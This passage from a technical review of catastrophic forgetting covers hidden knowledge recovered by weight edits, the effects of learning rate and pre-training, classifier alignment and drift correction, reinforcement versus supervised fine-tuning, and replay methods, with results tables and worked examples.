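Palit and colleagues built the three ingredients into the small Transformer's data or design. A model trained on ordinary text may not meet the same conditions, so they also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model. For the old knowledge, they used 422 facts about subjects such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. The model recalled 87% of these facts before fine-tuning.

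They fine-tuned the model on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind covered invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other covered real products and their manufacturers, which the model did not yet know. In both cases, the new facts and the old facts had no answers in common.

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded. With real products, it fell more slowly and never recovered. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the new names reveal. An invented person's name gives no clue to where they work, so once the predictions are in the right region, the shared direction can't help any further. A product's name often hints at its maker, as a car model's does. In the equation, m₁ then stays positive, and the shift settles at s = σm₁/m₂ instead of shrinking towards zero. What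 helps the model generalise to new products would thus also keep the old facts hidden.

The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of facts and the kinds of answer. Despite the recovery, the model recalled fewer of the old facts after 400 steps when trained on invented people (38%) than when trained on real products (55%), because the first collapse had been much deeper.

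The old facts were too varied for Palit and colleagues to compute one average shift, so they edited the weights instead. Singular value decomposition splits any change to a weight matrix into components, ordered by size, that each map one input direction to one output direction. In the minimal model, the new facts together produce the common shift through a single such component, which dominates the early update. The researchers therefore subtracted the largest component from the update to each of the 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random component of the same size.

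| New facts | Step | Old facts: no edit | Old facts: top removed | Old facts: random removed | New facts: no edit | New facts: top removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the top component restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component had no effect. The edit also removed much of the new learning, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this for real products, the researchers compared edited and unedited models at equal accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. At 66%, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore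 did more than return the model to an earlier stage, although its advantage was smaller at the higher accuracy.

This is strong evidence that much of the lost recall was recoverable in this model, but it covers only factual recall in one pre-trained model. Palit and colleagues also describe their minimal model as deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data, though the collapse may be more general. Vision transformers also use normalisation, and in class-incremental learning the new answers are always concentrated in the new classes. It is not yet known whether image features share enough structure to produce the same sequence.

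### When the loss becomes lasting

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between a model's outputs and its internal knowledge in a task other than factual recall. They trained a Transformer on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The share of omitted rules in its output quickly fell from about 50% to nearly zero. Yet the model could still interpret those rules when they appeared in its input, and it lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

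The suppression of deleted rules and the loss of their internal representations responded differently to the learning rate. With Adam and a learning rate of η, a weight whose steps keep the same direction travels a distance of about ηt in t steps, but one whose steps have random signs travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady change and 1/η² for a random drift. Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change take a third as many steps and a random drift a ninth as many. Suppression sped up like a steady change, and the loss of representations sped up like a random drift.

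Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise in the updates causes the deeper forgetting. They also tested a loss function that stopped pushing down options that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed at the same rate, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

They saw the same order of events in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after about step 100. If French returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned later, relearning was much slower. Unlike the facts in group A, neither French nor the deleted rules came back during fine-tuning, so hidden knowledge doesn't always return on its own.

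The best repair may depend on which kind of damage dominates. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) restored lost abilities with an edit nearly opposite to Palit and colleagues'. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks, then kept the large singular components of each update and removed the many small ones, which they regard as noise. On the benchmarks where fine-tuning had hurt performance, this recovered 81% of the lost performance on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks.

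The two results may be compatible, because the top component's role changes during training. In the small Transformer with feed-forward layers, when the collapse was deepest, the effect of removing this component was almost perfectly aligned with the common shift (cosine 0.97). After 1,200 steps, the alignment was much weaker (0.49). Late in training, the large components may mostly carry the new task, while the small ones hold accumulated noise of the kind Luo and colleagues describe. No experiment has compared the two edits on the same model. Part of the benefit may also come from making the update smaller, since blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones reversed 76% of the damage in Abro and Tahir's tests.

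## How pre-training, learning rate and training objective change the amount of forgetting

The transformer that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 ended at 10.4% accuracy. But a similar model can end near 90% after sequential fine-tuning, depending on its pre-training, the learning rate and the training objective.

### A slow body and a fast output layer

In *SLCA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks without storing any images. The model had already learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. With a learning rate of 0.005 for all weights, final accuracy was 41.8% and varied widely between runs. Final accuracy was 88.9% with what they call the slow learner, which uses a learning rate of 0.0001 for the body and 0.01 for the output layer. Joint training on all ten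 tasks reached 93.2%.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet-R, 200 bird species (CUB-200) and 196 car types (Cars-196), with each dataset split into ten tasks. They also tried a model with self-supervised pre-training, which learns from images without labels. The column headed "aligned" shows results with a repair of the output layer, described below.

| Benchmark | Pre-training | One rate, 0.005 | Slow body | Slow body, aligned | Joint |
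|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | labels | 41.8% | 88.9% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet-R | labels | 27.0% | 71.8% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| CUB-200 | labels | 40.0% | 68.1% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Cars-196 | labels | 27.6% | 49.7% | 67.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | no labels | 28.0% | 81.5% | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet-R | no labels | 45.8% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 72.8% |

The self-supervised model had also seen far fewer images in pre-training, so its lower scores aren't due only to the missing labels. But when Zhang and colleagues compared models pre-trained on the same 1,000-class ImageNet, the sequential-training scores of self-supervised models still tended to fall further below their joint-training scores. MoCo v3 and MAE were about equal in joint training, but MoCo v3 did much better in sequential training, possibly because its features needed smaller changes to fit the new tasks.

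The first two CIFAR-100 runs differ in more than the body's learning rate. The output layer's rate was 0.005 in one and 0.01 in the other, and the runs may also differ in masking, which leaves old classes out of the softmax. The slow learner trains only the output weights of the current task's classes, and *SLCA++* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the loss covers only those classes. It isn't clear whether the 0.005 baseline used the same loss, but the 41.8% result suggests masking, since an unmasked model would probably have ended nearer 10% after 20 passes over each task. Such details vary between papers, and *CODA-Prompt* (2022) reports two sequential baselines that differ in their output layer.

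The appendix of *SLCA* has a cleaner comparison, which keeps the output layer's rate at 0.01 and varies only the body's.

| Body's learning rate | CIFAR-100, labels | ImageNet-R, labels | CIFAR-100, no labels | ImageNet-R, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83.0% | 70.4% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| 0.0001 | 88.9% | 71.8% | 81.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.00001 | 88.8% | 62.6% | 81.6% | 59.2% |
| 0.000001 | 85.1% | 53.6% | 78.6% | 54.5% |
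| Frozen | 63.8% | 34.6% | 77.3% | 52.0% |

With labelled pre-training, the CIFAR-100 score rose from 41.8% to 83.0% when the body's learning rate dropped from 0.005 to 0.001, but the output layer's learning rate and perhaps the masking changed too. Lowering the body's rate further, to 0.0001, added six points. The body's learning rate clearly matters, but it may not account for the whole 47-point improvement.

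A lower learning rate isn't always better. On ImageNet-R, where the features have to change more, accuracy fell by 18 points as the learning rate dropped from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The self-supervised model did best on this dataset at 0.001. The low scores at the bottom of the table probably reflect a failure to learn the new tasks, but we can't distinguish this from forgetting using final accuracy alone.

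To find the source of the remaining loss, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the slow learner's features after each task, using all classes of the benchmark, including those still to come. The probe's accuracy tended to rise as the model learned more tasks, and at the end it almost matched joint training. The features were therefore still improving, and most of the remaining gap came from the output layer, whose weights for different tasks had never been trained together. The gap was wider on the bird and car benchmarks, whose classes are harder to tell apart. The probes tested only the slow learner, so they can't show how much the features had deteriorated at the higher learning rate.

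### Classifier alignment

Zhang and colleagues repair the output layer with a procedure they call classifier alignment:

1. After each task, they pass its training images through the body and store the mean μ(c) and covariance matrix Σ(c) of the features of each new class c.
2. Before testing, they draw 256 artificial feature vectors for every class seen so far from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
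3. They retrain the output layer on these vectors, with all classes in the softmax, and leave the body unchanged.

As in balanced fine-tuning, old and new classes now have equal numbers of examples. The method assumes that each class's features form one cluster, as they usually do after pre-training.

Long training on artificial features can make the output layer overconfident. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues divide the logits by 0.1 times the length of the logit vector before the softmax. Logits of (3, 4) have length 5, so they are divided by 0.5 and become (6, 8). If the logits double, the divisor doubles too and the result is still (6, 8), so training can't reduce the loss just by making all logits larger. On CIFAR-100, alignment raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7%, and this normalisation raised it to 91.5%. On cars, alignment gained 18 points and normalisation added nothing.

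Alignment also helps when the body is frozen. On bird classification, it raised the frozen model's accuracy from 60.4% to 83.7%, a point below the aligned slow learner. The pre-trained features could therefore already separate the species, and the output layer was the main obstacle. On ImageNet-R, the frozen model reached only 51.8% with alignment, against 77.0% for the slow learner, so the body had to adapt.

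The procedure stores no images, but its statistics can be large. A covariance matrix for 768 features has about 590,000 entries, so storing one for each of 100 classes takes 59 million, over two thirds of the number of weights in the model. Nearly half of these entries are duplicates because the matrices are symmetric. Storing only each feature's mean and variance for each class reduces the total to 0.18% of the model's size. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet-R.

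### Correcting the stored statistics for drift

Training on later tasks changes the body, so the stored mean for cats no longer matches the features the body produces for a cat photograph at test time. Retraining the output layer on outdated statistics can put the boundary between cat and cow in the wrong place.

*SLCA++* roughly corrects for this. Training on new classes tends to shorten the feature vectors of old classes, so Zhang and colleagues multiply each stored mean by 1 / (1 + 0.02n), where n is the number of tasks learned since. After ten tasks, the means from the first task are multiplied by 0.85. This shortens the means but does not change their direction.

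Rao and colleagues, in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, estimate the drift from the new task's images. They pass each image through the body as it was before the task and as it is afterwards, and scale both feature vectors to length 1. They then find the matrix A that minimises

sum over images of ‖A f(before) − f(after)‖² + γ‖A‖²

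where γ is a small constant that discourages large entries in A. The matrix updates the statistics of every old class:

μ(c) becomes A μ(c), and Σ(c) becomes A Σ(c) Aᵀ

Suppose training on cows and horses swaps two features. From the cow and horse images, A learns to swap the two coordinates. It then changes a stored cat mean of (2, 0) to (0, 2) and swaps the two variances as well. This correction needs no cat photographs, but it is accurate only if cat features move in the same way as cow and horse features.

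A linear map left noticeable errors, while a small neural network overfitted. Rao and colleagues therefore also tried a mixture,

T(f) = c₁ A f + c₂ ψ(f), with c₁ + c₂ = 1

where ψ is a small neural network. The weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, and a penalty keeps the linear part dominant. To update a class, they sample features from its old distribution, apply T and compute a new mean and covariance. These are the final accuracies with labelled pre-training:

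| Benchmark | Uncorrected | Linear | Mixture | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 68.6% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| CUB-200 | 76.6% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Cars-196 | 54.5% | 46.8% | 74.1% | 83.8% |

The linear correction made results worse on birds and cars, probably because those tasks are small. A bird task has about 600 training images, too few to determine a map between 768-dimensional vectors in every direction. Rao and colleagues pull A towards "no change" when images are scarce, but this wasn't enough. Adding unlabelled images from unrelated collections raised the linear version's accuracy on cars from 46.8% to 73.0%.

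On CIFAR-100 the mixture still scored below the aligned slow learner, which reached 91.5% without any drift correction. Preventing drift can work as well as correcting it. Rao and colleagues combined prevention and correction by penalising changes to the new images' features during training. With the mixture, this gave 91.0% on CIFAR-100 and 79.9% on cars. On birds, the penalty alone reached 86.8% and adding the correction lowered the score to 85.9%, which suggests that errors in estimating a small drift can do more damage than the drift itself.

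### Model size and the amount of pre-training

The slow learner depends on pre-trained features that need little change. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) had already found that large pre-trained models forget less. They pre-trained vision transformers of several sizes on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned them on five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. The smallest model, with 5.7 million parameters, lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. On a sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the largest lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most.

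These figures show that a learning rate of 0.005 for later tasks is not destructive in every setting. They look far better than the 41.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured at the same rate, on the same ten-task benchmark and with a model of the same size. But Ramasesh and colleagues used the task-incremental setting, so old and new classes didn't compete. They also limited the size of each gradient and trained for 200 steps per task, compared with roughly 780 smaller-batch steps in the other study.

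A domain-incremental test used the same labels and output layer for both tasks but changed the images. For example, the images labelled "aquatic mammals" changed from dolphins to whales. Larger model size and pre-training greatly reduced forgetting here too. But every label had examples in both tasks, so the test couldn't reveal a bias against classes absent from the newer task.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that pre-trained ResNets forgot much less than ResNets trained from scratch, even when both had the same accuracy on the first task. They matched the accuracies by shortening the pre-trained networks' fine-tuning. The result suggests that pre-trained models don't forget less only because they learn the first task better. Making the networks larger gave no clear benefit without pre-training.

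Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that pre-training separates the features of different classes. On a measure of overlap between the features of old and new classes, where zero means perpendicular, a 101-layer ResNet scored 0.91 when trained from scratch and 0.47 when pre-trained. This fits the update rule for the output layer, where less overlap means less change to old images' scores. However, the evidence is correlational, and they call this only a partial explanation.

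They also found that forgetting decreased steadily as pre-training went on. But in 2025 Springer and colleagues reported "catastrophic overtraining", in which a language model with more pre-training could be better before fine-tuning but worse afterwards on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

### Larger steps and sharper models

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this reversal to the learning rate. They fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters on a dialogue dataset at various learning rates, then tested them on six general tasks. Among runs with the same training loss, those with higher rates had lost more general ability. Higher rates also rotated the models' internal representations further from their original directions.

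To see why, they moved the weights gradually along individual training steps. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while each further increase in length reduced the loss by less. As an invented example, suppose a step of length s rotates the representations by s degrees and lowers the loss by 2s − s². A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, which is 0.53 degrees of rotation per unit of loss removed. A step of 0.8 lowers it by 0.96, which is 0.83 degrees per unit. The representations therefore rotate further when a model reaches the same loss in large steps than in small ones.

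The same reasoning links forgetting to sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Sharpness also appears in Mirzadeh and colleagues' upper bound on forgetting. In plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Reducing it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises 2/η from 2,000 to 20,000, so the finished model may be much sharper than earlier versions. A fine-tuning step that would have caused little forgetting in an earlier version can then cause more.

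Checkpoints from the pre-training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, fit this account. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning and the rotation of the representations also rose at that point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, and not just the amount of data, causes overtraining. The timing is good evidence, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved that lowering the rate causes the rise in sharpness.

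This may also explain part of the disagreement with the results on vision transformers. Ramasesh and colleagues compared the best trade-off each model reached over a range of fine-tuning learning rates, whereas the overtraining tests held the rate fixed. A sharper model could forget more at a given rate and still do well at a lower one.

Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that doesn't impair performance on the new task. But they compared runs by training loss, so their results don't show how much a low rate might reduce accuracy on new test examples.

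Since much of the rotation happens in the first steps of fine-tuning, a learning rate that starts low and rises later might be safer than a constant one. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a similar schedule from an upper limit on how much each step can make the model forget. This limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, so the rate can double without raising the limit when the loss falls to a quarter of its initial value.

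### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The training objective can matter as much as the learning rate. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters on successive simulated tasks. Such models take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. The model attempts each task and receives a reward only for success, and training makes the actions in better attempts more likely. All updates were low-rank, which restricts how each weight matrix can change.

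On three sets of tasks, forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 points. The negative value means that success on earlier tasks rose in the third set. Final success rates were 81.2%, 93.2% and 89.8%, compared with 85.8%, 95.7% and 90.5% for joint training. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the task order, the lighting, the camera position or the model.

By contrast, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations, led to 78.7 points of forgetting on the first set, and average success fell from about 57% before training to 29.9%. On tasks kept out of training, success fell from 51.5% to 1.1%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 57.1%.

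#### Staying close to the original model

Hu and colleagues explain the difference with an argument from Shenfeld and colleagues' work on language models. Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy: the model learns from actions that it chose itself. Training can strengthen an action only after the model has tried it, so probability moves gradually away from what the original model would do. Demonstrations can require actions that the original model would almost never choose. The KL divergence measures the distance between the two:

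KL(new ‖ original) = sum over actions a of new(a) × log(new(a) / original(a))

Suppose a robot can grasp a bowl in three ways. The original model grasps it from the side 60% of the time, from above 39% and by the rim 1%, and only the last two succeed. In reinforcement learning, the model will try grasping from above far more often than by the rim. If it ends up always grasping from above, the divergence from the original model is log(1/0.39) = 0.94 nats. If it instead learns to copy demonstrations that all use the rim, the divergence is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats. Both models pick up the bowl every time, but the second has moved much further from the original.

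Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlates with this divergence. Many reinforcement learning methods also include an explicit penalty on it in the loss, which could be the real reason they forget less. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on ten tasks of ImageNet-R. Removing the penalty from two methods didn't reduce performance much, so their resistance to forgetting can't depend mainly on it. This result is consistent with the on-policy explanation but doesn't confirm it.

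#### Limits of the result

Reinforcement learning alone didn't prevent forgetting in the robot experiments. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using low-rank updates, forgetting rose to 40.9 points. With a network of only 12 million parameters, final success fell from about 67% before training to 13.1%. This network's measured forgetting was only 11.4 points because it had learned so little of each task.

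Hu and colleagues suggest that large models are safer because they have so many dimensions that a new task's update should rarely point in a direction that matters to old knowledge. Peng and colleagues found that real updates often do point in such directions, which weakens that argument. Hu and colleagues also estimated the average curvature of the pre-training loss along the new task's gradient, as a fraction of the largest curvature for any single weight. It was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. Because each figure is relative to that model's own largest curvature, the two figures compare how well the gradient avoids high-curvature directions, not the absolute damage.

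The robot tasks are also easier to keep apart than image classes, because a written instruction specifies which task to perform. The original model could also already do more than half of the first set. In class-incremental learning, a new class starts with untrained output weights and competes with all the old classes.

The amount of information in the training data may matter too. An attempt in reinforcement learning yields only success or failure, while a demonstration specifies every action. Hu and colleagues use this difference to explain why low-rank updates are enough to learn the tasks, but it also means supervised training has much more to fit, which could change the model more. The learning rate could also affect the comparison, since Rofin and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning causes less forgetting at lower rates.

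Using a lower learning rate for the body of the network did not help in this setting. Hu and colleagues tested the layered learning rates from *SLCA* with reinforcement learning on the first set of tasks. Forgetting was −0.6 points, close to the 0.3 of ordinary sequential fine-tuning, but final success fell from 81.2% to 69.9%. There was almost no forgetting to prevent, so the lower rate mainly made the new tasks harder to learn.

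## Replay: training on stored or generated examples of earlier tasks

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data for a new one, so the loss also depends on how well the model does the earlier tasks. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely used defence against forgetting when language models move to a new domain.

### The training loop

In its simplest form, known as experience replay, the model has a buffer of old examples and repeats four steps:

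1. Take a batch of new examples.
2. Draw some old examples from the buffer.
3. Compute the loss on both together and update the weights.
4. Decide whether to store any of the new examples.

Reservoir sampling is a common rule for choosing which examples to keep. Once a buffer of M examples is full, the nth example of the stream enters with probability M/n and overwrites a random stored one. Every example so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, even if the stream's length isn't known in advance.

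Replay corrects the output layer because training on photographs of cats pushes the cat logit up again. In the earlier worked example with frozen features, thirteen steps on the new image were enough for the model to assign the old image to the new class. One replay step on the old image would then restore the old class's lead on that image from about 0 to about 2. The step is large because the two classes are nearly tied on the old image. It would lower the new class's probability on the new image only from 98% to 95%.

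The gradient from old examples also reaches the layers before the output layer. If an update damages the features the network uses to recognise cats, the loss on the stored cat examples rises, and later updates counteract the damage.

Hickok (2025), in *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, defines the replay ratio as the number of replayed examples divided by the number of new ones. A ratio of 1 is standard, and it doubles the computation needed for training. The ratio doesn't depend on the buffer's size, so ten stored images can fill half of every batch if the model sees them repeatedly.

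Lanzillotta and colleagues use task-balanced sampling, in which every task so far supplies an equal share of each batch. Suppose CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks and the buffer holds 5% of each earlier task's images, or 250 per task. During the tenth task, random draws from the 5,000 new and 2,250 stored images would give the new task 69% of each batch and each old task about 3%. Balanced sampling gives each task 10%, but the model trains on each stored image 20 times as often as each new one.

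### Maximally interfered retrieval

A buffer usually holds far more examples than one batch can replay. Random draws waste some of the effort on examples that the new data would not harm. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, instead select the examples that the next update would damage most. The method first takes a trial step on the new batch alone:

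θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the loss on the new batch)

It then scores a stored example x by how much this step raises its loss:

score(x) = loss of x with weights θ′ − loss of x with weights θ

In the experiments, the method drew 50 random examples from the buffer, scored them and kept the ten with the highest scores. It then discarded the trial step and took a real step from θ, using the ten new examples and these ten old ones. The random draw limits the computation and keeps the selection varied.

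Suppose the new images are handwritten nines, and the trial step raises the loss on a stored four from 0.2 to 0.9 but lowers the loss on a stored zero from 0.2 to 0.1. The scores are 0.7 and −0.1, so the model replays the four, which resembles a nine. This score misses an example that the model has already forgotten if its loss has stopped rising. A variant therefore compares the loss after the trial step with the lowest loss recorded for that example.

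Aljundi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-10 tasks, with one pass over the data and one shared output layer.

| Stored images per class | Random: accuracy | Random: forgetting | Most interfered: accuracy | Most interfered: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.5% | 50.5 | 29.8% | 50.2 |
| 50 | 33.1% | 35.4 | 40.0% | 30.2 |
| 100 | 41.3% | 23.3 | 47.6% | 17.4 |

Without replay, accuracy was 18.4% and forgetting was 85.4 points. Joint training with a single pass reached 60.8% accuracy. Selection helped little with the smallest buffer but added six or seven points of accuracy with the larger ones.

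On a longer sequence of 20 tasks from MiniImageNet, selection reduced forgetting from 23.5 to 18.0 points but raised accuracy only from 24.7% to 25.2%. By the earlier formula, accuracy just after learning was about 47% with random replay and 42% with selection, so the model forgot less largely because it had learned each new task less well.

### How buffer size affects features and outputs

Lanzillotta and colleagues asked how large a buffer must be to prevent each kind of forgetting. They split CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CUB-200 into ten tasks each and varied the buffer from empty to nearly all the old data. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a pre-trained ResNet-50 on the CUB-200 bird images, and a pre-trained vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-100. After the last task, they compared the model's accuracy on old tasks with that of a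 linear probe.

Small buffers greatly reduced deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting declined much more slowly as the buffer grew. The gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. In the pre-trained networks, including the transformer, deep forgetting was negligible even with minimal replay, so almost all of the forgetting was in the output layer. The experiments included no vision transformer trained from scratch, so the transformer's stable features may be due more to pre-training than to its architecture.

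In a further test, Lanzillotta and colleagues narrowed the ResNet's features to ten numbers and trained it on four CIFAR-100 tasks of 25 classes. With 5% of the old data in the buffer, forgetting in points was:

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The gap remains, but a deep loss of 26 points is substantial. The claim that small buffers prevent deep forgetting therefore doesn't hold for every network, and is safest for pre-trained ones. The domain-incremental result also shows that features can deteriorate badly even when the classes never change.

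Replay can protect features more strongly if the buffer stores each image's features along with the image. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes FlowLess-R, which keeps a fixed copy of these features as a reference. On four image benchmarks, forgetting was 6.0 to 8.7 points lower with FlowLess-R than with ordinary replay.

### Neural collapse and the old classes

To explain the gap, Lanzillotta and colleagues use neural collapse, a pattern that appears in a classifier's features when training continues after the training error has reached zero. All training images of a class converge on the same feature vector, the class mean. The class means also spread out evenly, and each class's output weights point in the same direction as its mean. If μ̃(c) is the mean of class c after subtracting the average of all K class means, then

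μ̃(c) · μ̃(c′) = β if c = c′, and −β / (K − 1) if c ≠ c′

With four classes, the cosine between any two of these vectors is −1/3, as for lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners.

This pattern requires balanced data. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) predicted and then confirmed a different outcome for imbalanced data, called minority collapse. When classes have too few examples, their features shrink towards the origin and their output weights become alike, so the model can't tell them apart. In class-incremental learning without replay, every old class has too few examples. Task-balanced sampling prevents minority collapse by giving old and new classes equal shares of each batch. Minority collapse doesn't occur in task-incremental learning, where each task has its own softmax.

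#### Old classes as unfamiliar inputs

The output weights lie in the space spanned by the centred feature means of the current training classes, so the logits depend only on the part of an image's features that lies in that space. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured this part of the old classes' mean features during training without replay. Soon after each change of task, it fell almost to zero, the same level as for classes the model had never seen, so the output layer responded to the old classes as it would to unfamiliar ones.

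Any remaining information about cats lies outside S. Once the output weights have aligned with the class means, gradients no longer change that part of the features, but weight decay still shrinks it. The theorem for the mean features of an old class is

μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ⊥(t₀)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, t₀ is the step at which the collapsed pattern is established, and μ⊥ is the part of the class mean outside S. In words, the old class's mean shrinks by the same small fraction at every step. With λ = 0 it would stay where it was.

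The settings in these experiments give very different rates of decay. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so the mean shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step. If the decay acted throughout, the mean would shrink to 86% of its length after one further task of about 15,600 steps, and to 25% after nine. For the vision transformer, η was a thousand times smaller and each task took only about 800 steps, so the predicted decay is practically zero.

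Whether two old classes remain separable also depends on how widely their images scatter. Lanzillotta and colleagues divide the squared distance between the class means by the total variance of the two classes. This ratio, a lower bound on how well a linear classifier can separate them, is proportional to

1 / (β / v^(2(t − t₀)) + 1), with v = 1 − ηλ

Weight decay therefore affects the ratio in two opposing ways. It lowers the ratio by shrinking the old means, but it also keeps β, the squared length of the current class means, from growing, and a larger β would lower the ratio too. For example, with β = 1 and no shrinkage, the ratio is 0.5. If the old means shrink to half their length, it falls to 0.2. Without weight decay, the old means keep their length, but if β grows to 9, the ratio falls to 0.1.

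One experiment casts doubt on how much β matters in practice. β grew with each task because the output weight vectors of new classes started much shorter than those of old ones. Starting the new vectors at the same length as the old ones stopped β from growing but had a negligible effect on forgetting.

With replay, the theory treats an old class's features as a mixture of the collapsed pattern and the unfamiliar one. The share π of the collapsed pattern grows with the buffer. After long training, the separability ratio settles at a level proportional to

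r² = π² / (1 − π)²

Any buffer, however small, keeps this above zero, so old classes never become completely inseparable. But r² is only 0.012 when π is 0.1, compared with 1 when π is 0.5. The theorem rules out only total loss, and the evidence that a small buffer preserves most of the separability comes from the experiments.

### Many boundaries fit a small buffer

Even if the features still separate the old classes, the output layer can't learn to do so, because it learns those classes only from the stored images, whose features have collapsed to almost a single point per class. The collapse is stronger when the buffer is smaller.

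Suppose each image is represented by two features, with every stored cat image at (1, 0) and every stored cow image at (−1, 0). One output layer predicts "cat" when the first feature is positive. Another predicts "cat" when the first feature plus half the second is positive. Both classify every stored image correctly. But a cat image that isn't in the buffer might be at (1, −3). The first rule classifies it correctly, while the second gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and predicts "cow". Training on the stored images can't correct the second rule, because the second feature is zero in all of them and its weight receives no gradient.

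Lanzillotta and colleagues identify two ways in which the buffer misrepresents the old classes. It misses directions in which real images vary. For example, 25 stored images of cats can show variation in at most 24 directions, even if the features have hundreds of dimensions. The class means computed from the stored images are also further from the centre than the true class means.

To measure the effect of each error, they built linear classifiers for TinyImageNet from the mean and covariance of each class's features. Accuracy fell sharply when they ignored the true covariance, and fell further when they also replaced the true means with those of the stored images. A classifier built from the means and covariances of the stored images was less accurate than the network's own output layer.

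This suggests correcting the statistics instead of enlarging the buffer. Classifier alignment, described earlier, does something similar by storing means and covariances computed from all of a task's images before discarding the images. Balanced fine-tuning weights classes equally, but it still relies on the few stored images, so it can't restore the variation they lack.

*Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that replaying stored samples can increase forgetting in over-parameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than the data can determine. Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory covers the end of long training, so it doesn't describe the rapid losses at the start of a task.

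### Reducing the cost of replay

Hickok tried to reduce the number of replayed examples without losing accuracy. He pre-trained a vision transformer on 600 ImageNet classes and then trained it on 20 tasks of six classes each. He used less replay during each task and followed it with a "consolidation" phase, in which the model trained only on replayed examples from all previous classes. This phase resembles balanced fine-tuning but trains the whole network. The loss also penalised differences from the logits of earlier copies of the model.

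| Replay ratio during the task | Consolidation phase | Total replay | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | 100% | 73.8% |
| 0.45 | no | 45% | 72.6% |
| 0.25 | yes | 45% | 74.2% |
| 0.25 | yes | 100% | 76.1% |

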